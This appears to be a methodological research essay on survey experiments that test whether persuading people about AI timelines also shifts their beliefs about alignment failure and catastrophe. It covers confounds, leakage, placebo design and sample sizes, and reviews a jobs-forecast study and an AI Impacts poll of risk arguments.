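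| A placebo outcome changes | A general change in mood or use of the scale | A link between the placebo and the target that the researchers overlooked |
| People's beliefs change as their own conditional probabilities imply | Inference | A trait shared by people with large conditional differences and people whose beliefs change easily |

Changes in opposite directions are especially useful because the test doesn't depend on accurately estimating how large each change should be. Suppose someone shares McAleese's view that an aligned superintelligence could protect us from engineered pathogens. Reading an essay on short timelines should raise her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe and lower her estimate of the chance that a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. If the essay has only made her more pessimistic, both estimates should rise.

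The shared disposition could also be a general expectation that technology will be powerful, rather than pessimism. Someone who expects this might think that AI is more likely to destroy us and that medicine is more likely to stop pandemics. If the essay strengthened this expectation, worry about AI and worry about pandemics would also move in opposite directions. But if people in the control group who worry more about AI also worry more about pandemics, the main disposition is probably closer to pessimism.

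A question about earthquakes may also miss a disposition that concerns only AI. A reader might come to distrust AI companies and become gloomier about everything they do without worrying more about earthquakes. The question would miss people who adopt several views on AI together, too, as one of Converse's "packages". Researchers could add a placebo outcome about AI itself, such as how often today's chatbots reveal private information. People who distrust AI companies will probably give higher estimates, but the arrival date of advanced AI has little bearing on how often this happens.

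### Using each person's own conditional probabilities

Comparing changes in people's estimates with their own conditional probabilities can distinguish the two explanations even when the average effects are the same. Suppose half the participants say before the experiment that timelines make no difference to the chance of alignment failure. The other half think failure is 40 percentage points more likely if advanced AI arrives by 2035 than if it does not. An essay then raises everyone's probability of arrival by 2035 by 20 points. If people infer the risk of failure from the timeline, the estimated chance of failure should stay the same in the first half and rise by eight points in the second. If the essay has only made everyone more pessimistic to the same degree, the estimate should rise about equally in both halves.

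This comparison is not fully randomised, and people who see a strong connection may also be more attentive or more easily persuaded. Wyer's experiment with the invented gene avoided this problem by varying what participants read about the conditional probabilities. An AI experiment could similarly have a random half of participants first read an argument that alignment research needs many years whatever its budget. If participants infer one belief from the other, the timelines essay should then change this group's views about alignment more than the other group's.

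Survey correlations can differ from people's own conditional probabilities, so they may be a poor substitute. In Grossmann's podcast interview *How we connect our political beliefs*, the psychologist Mark Brandt reports that the way beliefs go together across society does not always match the way individuals connect them. He also finds that people's own connections are more useful for predicting how their opinions will change.

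These connections are hard to estimate from survey answers alone. *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs to explain belief change*, a study of beliefs about genetically modified food and vaccines, could estimate how strongly beliefs depended on one another only for the group as a whole. Its model also predicted how much people's beliefs would change but not in which direction. Asking participants for their conditional probabilities would give both the size and direction of the expected change, although they should answer well before the experiment so that the questions do not prompt the inference.

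### Estimating a mixture

An essay may change beliefs through inference and disposition at the same time. To estimate how much each contributes, researchers can write down what each explanation predicts for every untargeted belief, then fit this equation:

observed spillover = a × change predicted by inference + b × loading + error

The coefficient a is the fraction of the inference that people draw on average. The coefficient b is the change in the disposition, in standard deviations.

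For example, suppose that an essay adds 20 points to participants' average probability that advanced AI will arrive by 2035, and that their conditional differences are 0.15 for catastrophe, 0.2 for alignment failure, −0.1 for a severe pandemic and zero for an earthquake. Full inference would change these beliefs by 3, 4, −2 and 0 points. The second column below gives these changes in SDs, assuming each belief has an SD of 25 points. The last column shows what we would observe if people updated half as much as full inference implies and also became 0.1 SD more pessimistic.

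| Untargeted belief | Full inference (SD) | Loading | Observed spillover (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| Alignment failure | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Severe pandemic | −0.08 | 0.4 | 0.00 |
| Major earthquake | 0.00 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

We can recover the mixture by hand. Inference predicts no change in the earthquake estimate, so its rise of 0.03 must come from the disposition. Dividing 0.03 by the loading of 0.3 gives b = 0.1. The disposition accounts for 0.08 of the change in the catastrophe estimate, leaving 0.06 for inference. That is half the 0.12 that full inference would produce, so a = 0.5. With real data, every observed spillover contains some error, so we need a regression, which does the same calculation using all the beliefs at once.

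In this example, the pandemic estimate does not change because inference lowers it by 0.04 SD and pessimism raises it by the same amount. Researchers who measured only this belief would wrongly conclude that the essay had no effect beyond its target.

The regression can separate the two explanations only if they predict different spillovers for the chosen beliefs. Suppose the researchers measured only the first two beliefs in the table. A pure change in disposition of 0.19 SD would produce spillovers of about 0.15 and 0.13 SD, while full inference with no change in disposition would produce about 0.12 and 0.16 SD. Both pairs are within about 0.02 SD of the observed values. With 500 people in each group, the standard error of each spillover would be about 0.06 SD, too large to tell the explanations apart.

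The pandemic question separates the two explanations much better. The same change in disposition would raise the pandemic estimate by about 0.08 SD, while full inference would lower it by 0.08 SD. That difference is about two and a half standard errors with 500 people per group, and about five with 2,000. Adding one question like this can therefore help more than adding several for which the two explanations predict similar changes.

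Four beliefs are still very few for estimating two coefficients, and ten or more would be better. Because the same people answer every question, the errors in the different spillovers are correlated, and the analysis should account for this.

Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022) tested predictions of this kind in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*. In two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each, they used participants' initial answers to map how closely their political attitudes were connected. They then preregistered predictions about which other attitudes would change, and by how much, when a treatment changed attitudes on terrorism, crime or banking. Untargeted attitudes closer to the target on the map typically changed more.

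We cannot tell from this result whether inference or a shared disposition was responsible, because the map came from correlations. In a one-factor model, beliefs with high loadings are closely connected to all the others and change most when the disposition changes, so a treatment that worked only through a disposition could produce the same pattern. Comparing treatments with different targets would be more informative. If the treatments work only through a disposition, the same untargeted attitudes should change most whichever attitude the researchers target, whereas inference would often lead to a different ranking of changes for each target.

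### Problems with the loadings

The most serious problem for the mixture regression is that loadings estimated from correlations may already reflect people inferring one belief from another. This could happen in a population with no shared disposition, where everyone bases their views on alignment difficulty and catastrophe partly on their timelines. Suppose that for each SD by which their timelines are shorter, people rate alignment difficulty 0.5 SD higher and the chance of catastrophe 0.6 SD higher. Shorter timelines will then have a correlation of 0.5 with alignment difficulty and 0.6 with catastrophe. Alignment difficulty and catastrophe will have a correlation of 0.3 with each other because both depend on timelines.

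A one-factor model fits these three correlations perfectly. The loadings are 1 for timelines, 0.5 for alignment difficulty and 0.6 for catastrophe, so the "disposition" in the model is identical to timelines. If an essay shortened timelines by 0.2 SD, inference would change the other two beliefs by 0.10 and 0.12 SD, exactly in proportion to their loadings. The researchers might conclude that the essay had changed people's mood, even though everyone had reasoned from one belief to another.

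The loading of 1 might reveal this, but errors in measuring timelines would make it smaller and harder to notice. A better safeguard is to use treatments with different targets, as VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's second test allows. Researchers could also have one group read a gloomy article about something unrelated to AI, and use the article's effect on each belief in place of the loadings. If the article is irrelevant to beliefs about AI, its effects could not come from inference between those beliefs. But a brief change in mood may not affect beliefs the way lasting pessimism does.

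The loadings can also change over time. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out that a treatment that affects some answers directly, rather than through the factor, can change the correlations between them. Researchers should therefore estimate loadings from people's answers before they read the essay or from the control group's answers.

### What a null result leaves open

Even a precise finding of no spillover would not show how people first formed their beliefs. Someone may have decided years ago that advanced AI was close, inferred that alignment research would run out of time, and since forgotten how she reached that conclusion. If an essay now persuades her that advanced AI is further away, she may remain just as worried about alignment, even though that worry began with her belief that advanced AI was close.

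*Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* suggests that null results may be a reason to doubt that belief systems form through this kind of updating. That is possible, but an experiment on people with settled views is weak evidence of how those views formed. Coppock and Green offer another explanation for the consistent opinions of political elites. They suspect that party leaders, interest groups and commentators criticise elites for inconsistency until their opinions fit together. If something similar happens in communities that discuss AI risk, people's beliefs could become consistent over years of argument even though a single essay changes only one belief.

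The people whose timelines an essay changes may also be unusual. Coppock and Green note that beliefs may be easiest to change in people who connect them least to their other beliefs. Someone whose timelines support many of her other views may resist the essay completely, so she contributes nothing to either the first stage or the spillover. The experiment would then find no spillover because it had changed the timelines of people whose other views don't depend on them. Coppock and Green suggest trying several treatments on the same participants, hoping to change everyone's target belief at least once.

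## How to change one belief and measure the rest

*Leakage* occurs when a treatment meant to change one belief also carries information about another. Suppose an essay argues that AI will soon match human experts because companies now release a stronger system every few months. A reader may come to expect advanced AI sooner. She may also think that companies working this fast cannot be testing their systems properly, and expect alignment to fail for that reason. Her view of alignment has then changed because of what she learned about the companies, whatever she now thinks about timelines, so the essay is a poor tool for studying inference even if it shortens her timelines.

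### What readers fill in for themselves

Leakage can happen even when a text never mentions the other subject. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018), Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey asked 3,080 Americans to read about an unnamed country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, and all said whether they would support using force against it. They also answered questions about what the country had been like ten years earlier, including its region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States.

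In the simplest version of the experiment, describing the country as a democracy changed all of these background beliefs. Participants might therefore have opposed an attack because they pictured a rich, mostly Christian ally rather than because the country was a democracy.

Dafoe and colleagues call two versions of a text *information equivalent* if they leave readers with the same beliefs about the background and differ only on the factor under study. They expect most texts to fail this test, because readers know roughly which things go together and adjust their beliefs to match. For example, a reader who thinks rapid AI progress usually comes with fierce competition and weak regulation may revise her beliefs about both after reading an essay about the pace of AI progress that mentions neither.

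In an experiment on inference, the researchers want to measure some of this updating. A reader who becomes convinced that AI is close may infer that companies must be hurrying, but her answers will look the same as those of a reader who got that idea from a remark about frequent releases. Asking about the past, as Dafoe and colleagues did, helps a little to distinguish the two. The arrival date of advanced AI cannot affect how carefully companies tested their systems in 2023, so if an essay changes answers to that question, leakage is a likely explanation. But a reader could also take a near arrival as evidence that companies had been hurrying all along.

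### The exclusion restriction

To interpret a spillover ratio as the effect of one belief on another, researchers have to assume that the text affects the untargeted belief only through the target belief. Statisticians call this the *exclusion restriction*. When it fails, the ratio contains an error:

measured ratio = true ratio + (leakage ÷ first stage)

In the imagined experiment, the essay raised readers' probability of advanced AI within ten years by 12 points. Suppose this change raises their estimate of alignment failure by 2.4 points, and the essay's remark about careless companies raises it by another 3.6. The researchers would observe a six-point rise and calculate a ratio of 0.5, although the true ratio is 0.2. A less persuasive essay would make the error worse. If it raised the probability of advanced AI by only four points and the remark still added 3.6 points to the estimate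 of alignment failure, the measured ratio would be 1.1.

The division also assumes that the essay doesn't lengthen some people's timelines while shortening others'. Even if that assumption holds, the ratio describes only the people whose timelines changed, and it gives more weight to those whose timelines changed more.

### Fixing the background

Dafoe and colleagues tried three ways of preventing leakage. One was to tell participants that the situation was general, and not about a specific country in the news, which made little difference. Another was to add details about the country's alliances, trade and military strength. This worked better, but mainly for beliefs about those subjects, and participants still drew conclusions about the country's religion, race and oil reserves.

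The most successful approach was to make the difference between the two versions look like an accident. Participants read that an army officer had shot at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president died and the army took over; in the other the president and the democracy survived. Participants could not infer the country's religion from whether the president survived, and most background beliefs changed much less. Because participants might still have felt sympathy for a president who survived, the researchers wrote another version in which the officer shot at a dictator, whose death led to democracy. The estimated effect of democracy was similar, which suggests that sympathy was not responsible.

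Experiments on AI could borrow both of the methods that worked. Every version of an essay could give the same number of alignment researchers and the same safety budgets, to keep the background fixed. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes giving such information to some participants and withholding it from others, to learn how an effect arises. Suppose a timelines essay raises readers' estimates of catastrophe, except among those also told that alignment research will finish in time whether AI arrives early or late. Worry about alignment would then probably explain the rise, provided the extra information changed only readers' views on alignment.

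Specifying details can also backfire. Dafoe and colleagues point out that setting their scenario in the Middle East would make readers infer more about religion from the word "democracy", because democracy and religion are more closely related there. Too many details also make a text hard to believe. For example, readers may doubt that companies racing to build AI within five years would leave their safety budgets unchanged.

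Researchers can easily invent an accident that affects timelines, such as a fire that either destroys or spares the only factory able to make the next generation of AI chips. This would probably isolate timing better than an essay could, but not completely, because losing the factory would also make chips scarcer, so fewer organisations could build advanced AI. It would also measure what people think about an invented world, not whether their beliefs about the real one change together.

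### Choosing the essays

Researchers need real arguments to change what participants believe about the real world, but an essay arguing for one belief may also imply things about others. Researchers can check for this beforehand by asking other people what each essay implies about companies, governments and alignment, then rewriting the passages responsible. Small unintended implications will probably remain. If 200 people read each essay and report their own beliefs, researchers will have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 SD between the readers of two essays, but the spillovers they hope to study may be only 0.05 SD.

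Another safeguard is to use several essays for each crux. One essay might argue for short timelines from the growth of computing power and another from forecasters' opinions. If readers infer alignment difficulty from timelines alone, each essay's spillover should be roughly proportional to its effect on beliefs about timelines. If only the essay about frequent releases has a spillover, leakage is the better explanation. In *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024) address the similar problem that an experiment's results may depend on its topic.

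More participants cannot make up for too few essays. If leakage varies between essays with an SD of 0.05, a result based on one essay will typically be off by about 0.05, however many people read it. Averaging over ten essays reduces this error to about 0.016, but it does not reduce leakage that all ten share, such as the impression that AI is dangerous.

Comparing readers of an essay for short timelines with readers of an essay for long timelines can cancel some of the leaks that the two essays share. In the earlier example, the essay for short timelines moved beliefs about timelines by 12 points and raised the estimated chance of alignment failure by six, with 2.4 points coming through inference and 3.6 through a leak. If that leak is unease that any essay about advanced AI would produce, an equally persuasive essay for long timelines lowers the estimate by 2.4 points through inference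 and raises it by 3.6 through unease, a net rise of 1.2. The two groups then differ by 24 points on timelines and 4.8 on alignment failure, which gives the correct ratio of 0.2.

This works only if both essays make readers equally uneasy. If the essay for long timelines is reassuring and lowers the estimate by an extra 3.6 points, the groups will differ by 12 points on alignment, and the ratio will be 0.5 again. Writing both alarming and reassuring essays for each position is therefore worthwhile.

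### Placebo texts, mood and placebo outcomes

The comparison group should read something of the same length, so that both groups spend as much time and effort before answering. An article about gardening controls for the effort of reading but not for having just thought about AI, while an article about AI controls for both but may change beliefs about AI risk. Porter and Velez (2022), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, found that researchers use placebos inconsistently, and recommend averaging over many of them when nobody knows exactly what a placebo should control for.

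Including a placebo argument makes it harder to overestimate the influence of the real ones, as an informal poll shows. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, one of eleven arguments for AI risk was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling. It ranked third from last at raising catastrophe estimates, but overall its results looked much like those of the real arguments.

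If a separate group reads something gloomy but unrelated to AI, the text needs to be about as upsetting as the AI essays, which a pretest can check. It also needs to be free of lessons that apply to AI. For example, a report on a preventable famine might make readers doubt that governments respond to danger in time, which is one of the cruxes. An account of a nineteenth-century shipwreck would probably be safer, though sadness about drowned sailors may not affect people's answers in the same way as fear of AI.

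Placebo outcomes, such as fear of earthquakes, help detect changes in mood but not leakage, because an essay about AI gives readers no information about earthquakes. To check for leakage, Dafoe and colleagues recommend measuring beliefs that the text could plausibly change, that could influence the main outcome, and that concern something the target factor does not affect in the real world. The question about how companies tested their systems in 2023 meets these conditions fairly well. Few questions meet all three perfectly, so Dafoe and colleagues advise using several.

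### Asking the questions

Asking participants for their beliefs before they read anything makes the results more precise, because researchers can then account for the large differences that already existed between people. In six studies, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found little sign that this makes people stick to their first answers, a fear that has led many researchers to avoid it.

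Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran a larger test, reported in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. Their six experiments on 13,163 American adults asked for some opinions twice and others only once. Asking twice did make effects smaller, by about 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%), and putting more questions between the two answers did not prevent this. But in the experiments where each person received only one treatment, asking twice cut standard errors by 31–48%, and the researchers still recommend it for most purposes.

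The effects shrank by 54% among people who could correctly report whether their answer had changed, and by only 2% among the rest. This may be because people who remember their first answer try to stay consistent with it. Jordan and colleagues treat this evidence as only suggestive, because the treatment itself affected who reported correctly.

Asking participants the same questions twice could make inference look weaker than it is, because pressure to answer consistently might shrink the spillover proportionally more than the first stage. A participant who has just read ten minutes of argument about timelines has an obvious excuse for changing her answer on timelines, but not on alignment. If the pressure shrinks both effects by the same proportion, the spillover ratio stays the same.

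Researchers should ask for conditional probabilities in an earlier session, perhaps a week before. If they ask only a random half of participants, they can check whether the questions themselves prompt an inference. Some people will not return for the second session, and *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* warns that the promised gains in precision assume the design doesn't reduce the sample. If researchers assign essays only when people return, earlier dropouts will make the sample smaller and perhaps less typical but will not bias the comparison between groups.

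The first session is also a good time to measure attention. *Analyze the Attentive and Bypass Bias* recommends asking factual questions about a short passage that everyone reads before the experiment. In several replications, people who answered these questions well showed stronger treatment effects, and asking the questions did not significantly change the effects. Removing participants who fail a question about the treatment essay is riskier, because different kinds of people may find each essay easy to follow.

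Question order matters because answering a question about timelines may remind people that timelines are relevant to alignment. Dafoe and colleagues randomised the order of their questions and detected no relevant order effects. In an AI experiment, half the participants could answer the alignment question first and half the timelines question first. If the spillover appears only when timelines come first, people can draw the inference but may not do so unprompted. Detecting a difference between the two halves as large as the average spillover would take four times as many participants as detecting the spillover itself with the same power.

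Giving each person several essays in turn may reduce the number of participants needed, but an earlier essay may still influence answers after a later one. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that when people see two treatments in random order, combining both rounds of answers gives a biased estimate unless this carryover is equal, on average, in the two orders. The bias is half the difference in carryover, so a difference of 0.04 SD would distort the estimate of a 0.05 SD spillover by 0.02 SD.

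The usual check for carryover is unlikely to detect such a difference, because it generally has less power than the test for the treatment effect. Liu and Zhang still endorse these designs where researchers have good reason to expect equal carryover, but that expectation is hard to defend for essays on connected beliefs about AI. It is safer to give each person one essay, or to base the main analysis on the answers people give after their first essay.

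A follow-up can detect inferences that people draw later. Coppock and Green contacted participants in one of their studies again after ten days and after a month, when the effects on target attitudes had weakened but were still significant. When the effect on the target attitude is weaker, delayed effects on other attitudes are harder to detect. People may also skip the follow-up because what they read frightened them, and then the groups will no longer be comparable.

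### How many participants

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the 5% significance level, a comparison of two equal groups needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the 2 is there because both groups' averages contain sampling error. If each person's earlier answer has a correlation of *r* with the later one, adjusting for it multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, this is 0.51, so the researchers need about half as many people.

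The table assumes a first stage of 0.25 SD.

| Effect to detect | Size (SD) | People per group | With an earlier answer (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 0.25 | 250 | 130 |
| Spillover half as large | 0.125 | 1,000 | 510 |
| Spillover one fifth as large | 0.05 | 6,300 | 3,200 |
| Spillover one tenth as large | 0.025 | 25,000 | 13,000 |

An experiment large enough to show that an essay shortens people's AI timelines may be far too small to show whether it changes their other beliefs. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting a change in another belief one fifth as large as the change in timelines takes 25 times as many people.

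A correlation of 0.7 reduces the standard error by 29%, slightly less than the reductions Jordan and colleagues found. But if asking twice also shrinks the spillover from 0.05 to 0.04 SD, the study will need about 5,000 people per group instead of 3,200. That is still fewer than the 6,300 it would need if it asked only once.

Detecting a spillover is also easier than measuring it precisely. With 3,200 people per group and a first stage of 0.25 SD, an estimated spillover ratio of 0.2 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.34. That interval could include both the ratio expected from inference and the ratio expected from a shared disposition.

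Two changes can reduce the sample size needed. Researchers could ask four questions about alignment instead of one and average the answers. If the questions correlate at 0.5 with one another and the essay affects them equally, the number needed falls from 3,200 people per group to 2,000. Researchers could also compare essays for short and long timelines directly. If the essays each shift timelines by 0.25 SD in opposite directions, the groups will differ by 0.5 SD on timelines and by 0.1 SD on a belief that moves one fifth as much. Detecting the 0.1 SD difference takes about 800 people per group.

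### A complete design

An experiment could, for example, split 12,000 people into six equal groups. Four groups read essays, with each group assigned one position: timelines are short, timelines are long, alignment is hard, or alignment is easy. Each position has ten essays, five alarming and five reassuring, and each participant reads only one. People in the fifth group each read one of several placebo texts, and those in the sixth read about the shipwreck. The essays' tone comes from the language and from subjects such as lost jobs or new medicines, never from claims about how controllable AI systems are.

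A week earlier, everyone answers the main questions and completes the attention check, and a random half also give their conditional probabilities. If a fifth of people do not return, the researchers need to recruit 15,000. After reading, participants estimate:

- the chance that AI will match human experts at most intellectual work by 2035
- the chance that developers will fail to align such AI if they build it
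- the chance of an AI catastrophe if they build it

They also answer six placebo questions about unrelated dangers, such as earthquakes, and the question about testing in 2023. The questions appear in random order, and each keeps the same response format throughout because AI Impacts found that the format affects answers. A follow-up comes a month later.

If each timelines essay shifts beliefs about timelines by 0.25 SD in the direction it argues for, and the true spillover ratio is one fifth, the groups reading about short and long timelines should differ by 0.1 SD on alignment failure. If leakage also varies between essays with an SD of 0.05, the standard error is about 0.03 SD, and the study has about 85% power. Roughly half of the sampling variance comes from the participants and half from the essays.

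Before collecting data, the researchers write down what each explanation predicts. Each cell in the table gives the change in the estimated chance of alignment failure, then the change in the average answer to the placebo questions. Both are in standard deviations, compared with the placebo text.

| Timelines essay | Readers infer | Tone changes mood | The news itself changes mood |
|---|---|---|---|
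| Short, alarming | +0.05, 0 | +0.05, +0.04 | +0.05, +0.04 |
| Short, reassuring | +0.05, 0 | −0.05, −0.04 | +0.05, +0.04 |
| Long, alarming | −0.05, 0 | +0.05, +0.04 | −0.05, −0.04 |
| Long, reassuring | −0.05, 0 | −0.05, −0.04 | −0.05, −0.04 |

The last column covers people who find it depressing that advanced AI is close, however cheerfully the essay puts it. Their answers to the alignment question look exactly like those of people who draw the inference. Only the placebo questions separate the two groups, which is why the design has six of them. If each placebo question has a loading of 0.3 on pessimism, their average has a loading of about 0.6, so a change in mood affects the average twice as much as it affects a single question. The study would still have only about a 70% chance of detecting the change in the last column, so researchers should not rely on the placebo questions alone.

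The alignment essays provide another test. They discuss only what would happen once someone builds advanced AI, so a reader who accepts that alignment is hard should raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe but has little reason to shorten her timelines. She might lengthen them if she expects governments to slow development. If readers shorten their timelines anyway, that would suggest that the two beliefs reflect a shared disposition or belong to a set of views that people adopt together.

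The researchers would count the results as evidence for inference if alignment estimates followed the direction of the timelines essays in both tones, answers to the placebo questions did not, and the spillover was larger among people whose own conditional probabilities implied a larger one. They would count the results as evidence for a disposition if answers to the placebo questions moved with answers to the AI questions, the shipwreck text affected the same beliefs most strongly, and the alignment essays shortened timelines. If answers about testing in 2023 also followed the timelines essays, the researchers would not credit the spillover to inference, because leakage could explain it.

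If the short-timelines and long-timelines groups differed by 0.5 SD on timelines but not at all on alignment estimates, the confidence interval would exclude ratios above about 0.13. This would count against inference if the participants' own conditional probabilities implied a ratio of 0.2, because their alignment estimates would have changed less than those probabilities implied. If the probabilities implied a ratio of 0.05, the study would be too small to tell.

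## Randomized experiments with arguments about AI

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like the one just described. Existing studies are smaller or simpler, and each includes only part of the design. The one closest to the timelines example gave people different dates for the arrival of advanced AI and asked how worried they were about their jobs.

### Three dates for the same forecast

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned each person to a control group or to read one of three short texts forecasting that "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, a 2025 news release from Menon's university, UC Merced, each text described experts who expected AI and robots to replace people in many kinds of work, from software engineering to nursing.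 Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies.

If people draw inferences from timelines, the earlier dates should worry them more. A thirty-year-old who learns that AI could take her job in 2026 has decades of work to lose, but by 2060 she would be close to retirement. Menon and Zhang expected the same result based on construal level theory, a psychological theory of how an event's distance in time affects the way people judge it.

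Accounts of the result differ. The paper's abstract, which appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss. The news release first states that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious". But it later reports, consistent with the abstract, that people who read about imminent AI were not significantly more alarmed than people who read about distant AI, and that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. The earlier statement probably refers to readers of all three texts taken together, who were slightly more worried about technological unemployment than the control group.

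Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have worked best because it was the most believable. That may be right, but shorter timelines seem unlikely to explain the extra worry. Anyone who already expected automation before 2060 would have read a forecast that put it later than they expected. If their worry depended on their timelines, it should have fallen.

A more likely cause is the description of how many jobs AI could do, which all three texts included. Comparing the 2026 group with the 2060 group removes most of the description's effect and shows no significant difference in worry.

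### Did the forecasts change people's timelines?

The forecasts seem to have barely changed people's expectations of when automation would happen, so the lack of a difference is at most weak evidence against inference. According to UC Merced's release, people who read about rapid AI development predicted that automation "might come somewhat sooner", but the forecasts did not meaningfully alter views on when job losses would occur. Menon and Zhang described Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn".

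The sample was also too small to detect most of the spillovers we would expect. If the four groups were equal, each had 610 people, and the formula in the previous section gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 SD between two of them. To change worry by that much, the forecasts would have had to change expected dates by 0.32 SD if the spillover ratio was a half, or by 0.8 SD if it was a fifth. A change of 0.8 SD in expected dates would be enormous for a short text, and much larger than the small changes Menon and Zhang describe. If the forecasts changed expected dates by 0.2 SD and the ratio was a half, the study would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting the spillover.

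Combining the three texts makes slightly smaller effects detectable: comparing 1,830 readers with 610 controls can detect effects as small as about 0.13 SD. This may be why the three texts together had a significant effect when the 2026 and 2030 texts separately did not.

The forecasts had no significant effect on support for universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation or funding for job retraining, even when Menon and Zhang combined all three texts. Zhang had reached a similar conclusion in a 2022 paper subtitled *Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences*. But policy preferences are less directly related to timelines than worry is, so we should expect the forecasts to affect them even less. Suppose a forecast shifts expected dates by 0.2 SD, worry changes half as much as dates, and support for a policy changes half as much as worry. The effect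 on support would then be 0.05 SD, far too small for this study to detect. People may also become more worried about losing their jobs without coming to think that the government could help.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that putting an earlier date on a forecast doesn't alarm people much. It is weak evidence about how accepting an earlier date changes people's other beliefs, because few participants may have accepted it. Its questions were also about jobs rather than alignment or catastrophe. A follow-up on AI risk could give reasons for the date, so that more people accept it.

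### Arguments for AI risk

AI Impacts' informal poll, discussed in the previous section, directly measured how arguments for AI risk change people's estimates of catastrophe. AI Impacts surveyed about 570 people in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each then read one of ten arguments for AI risk, or the control argument about music production, and answered the same question again. In its write-up, AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and does not explain how it assigned arguments to participants.

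In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. Estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, and rose by an average of about 1.3 percentage points across the ten real arguments. These percentages imply that about 100 people went up and 75 went down. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The 1.3 points is a before-and-after change, so to find the effect of the arguments themselves, we would need to subtract the change among people who read about music.

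Arguments can persuade people that alignment is likelier to fail and still change their average catastrophe estimate only slightly. If readers think catastrophe is 13 percentage points more likely when alignment fails than when it doesn't, a ten-point rise in their estimated chance of failure adds only 1.3 points to their catastrophe estimate. But the arguments may instead have just made people uneasy, and this study can't distinguish the two cases because it measured only the catastrophe estimate.

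This makes the ranking of the arguments difficult to interpret. The three that raised estimates most were the "catastrophic tools" argument, the argument that people with much more power might choose futures that others would consider catastrophic, and the argument that events could move too fast for humans to control. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next. One of these, the "second species" argument, compares AI with a species that has abilities superior to ours and could dominate us as we dominate other animals. The "powerful black boxes" argument was among the weakest. AI Impacts summarises it as the claim that systems are more likely to have undesired effects when nobody understands the mechanisms inside them.

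The argument about speed mainly concerns society's ability to respond, and the argument about black boxes mainly concerns alignment difficulty. The speed argument could have ranked higher without being more persuasive if readers' catastrophe estimates depend more on the belief it targets. For example, if the black-box argument raises the estimated chance of alignment failure by ten points, and readers' conditional difference between alignment failure and catastrophe is 0.1, their catastrophe estimates will rise by one point. If the speed argument raises the estimated chance of an inadequate response by only four points, but the conditional difference for that belief is 0.5, catastrophe estimates will rise by two points.

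The ranking may also be mostly noise. With eleven arguments and 500 people, about 45 people read each argument. If the changes in their estimates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average change for each argument would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is larger than the average effect across all the arguments.

The question's wording almost entirely excludes one crux, whether and when very advanced AI will be developed. The question is about what will happen if humanity develops such AI, so a person who becomes convinced that it will never exist has no reason to change her answer. None of the ten arguments was mainly about timelines either. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* also appeared, predicted that many unworried people would be "a lot more worried" if they shared the commenter's short timelines.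 The poll could not test this prediction about spillover.

### Counterarguments and the form of the question

Listing counterarguments under an argument can reverse its effect. AI Impacts did this in the first round of the poll, and among 40 people who saw the counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. In the second and fourth rounds, without counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Different people took part in each round, so this was not a randomised comparison, but the 21–7 split is unlikely to be due to chance.

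People may have been responding rationally, since someone who already knew the argument but had never heard the objections would have learned more from the objections. For example, one objection to the "second species" argument is that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones but do not wipe them out. A reader who had assumed that a more capable group always destroys a less capable one might reasonably lower her estimate after reading this.

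Spillover experiments could usefully test counterarguments as separate treatments, giving one group the argument and another group the objections, which should shift the target belief in opposite directions. Researchers would have to check that each objection concerns the same crux as its argument. For example, AI Impacts pairs the claim that people will hand over most decisions to more competent AI systems with the reply that people could track how trustworthy the systems are and make them compete for users. The claim is about what AI will be able to do, while the reply is partly about how society will respond, so if the reply lowers someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, researchers can't tell which belief changed.

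The response format also made a large difference. Some participants typed a number, others moved a slider and others chose a button marked with a range. People using the slider changed their answers more in both directions, probably because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place. People using the buttons gave much lower estimates from the start. Nathan Young, who ran the poll with a colleague at AI Impacts, thought this was because the buttons included options for less than 1% and for 1–5%, which made low answers seem more acceptable.

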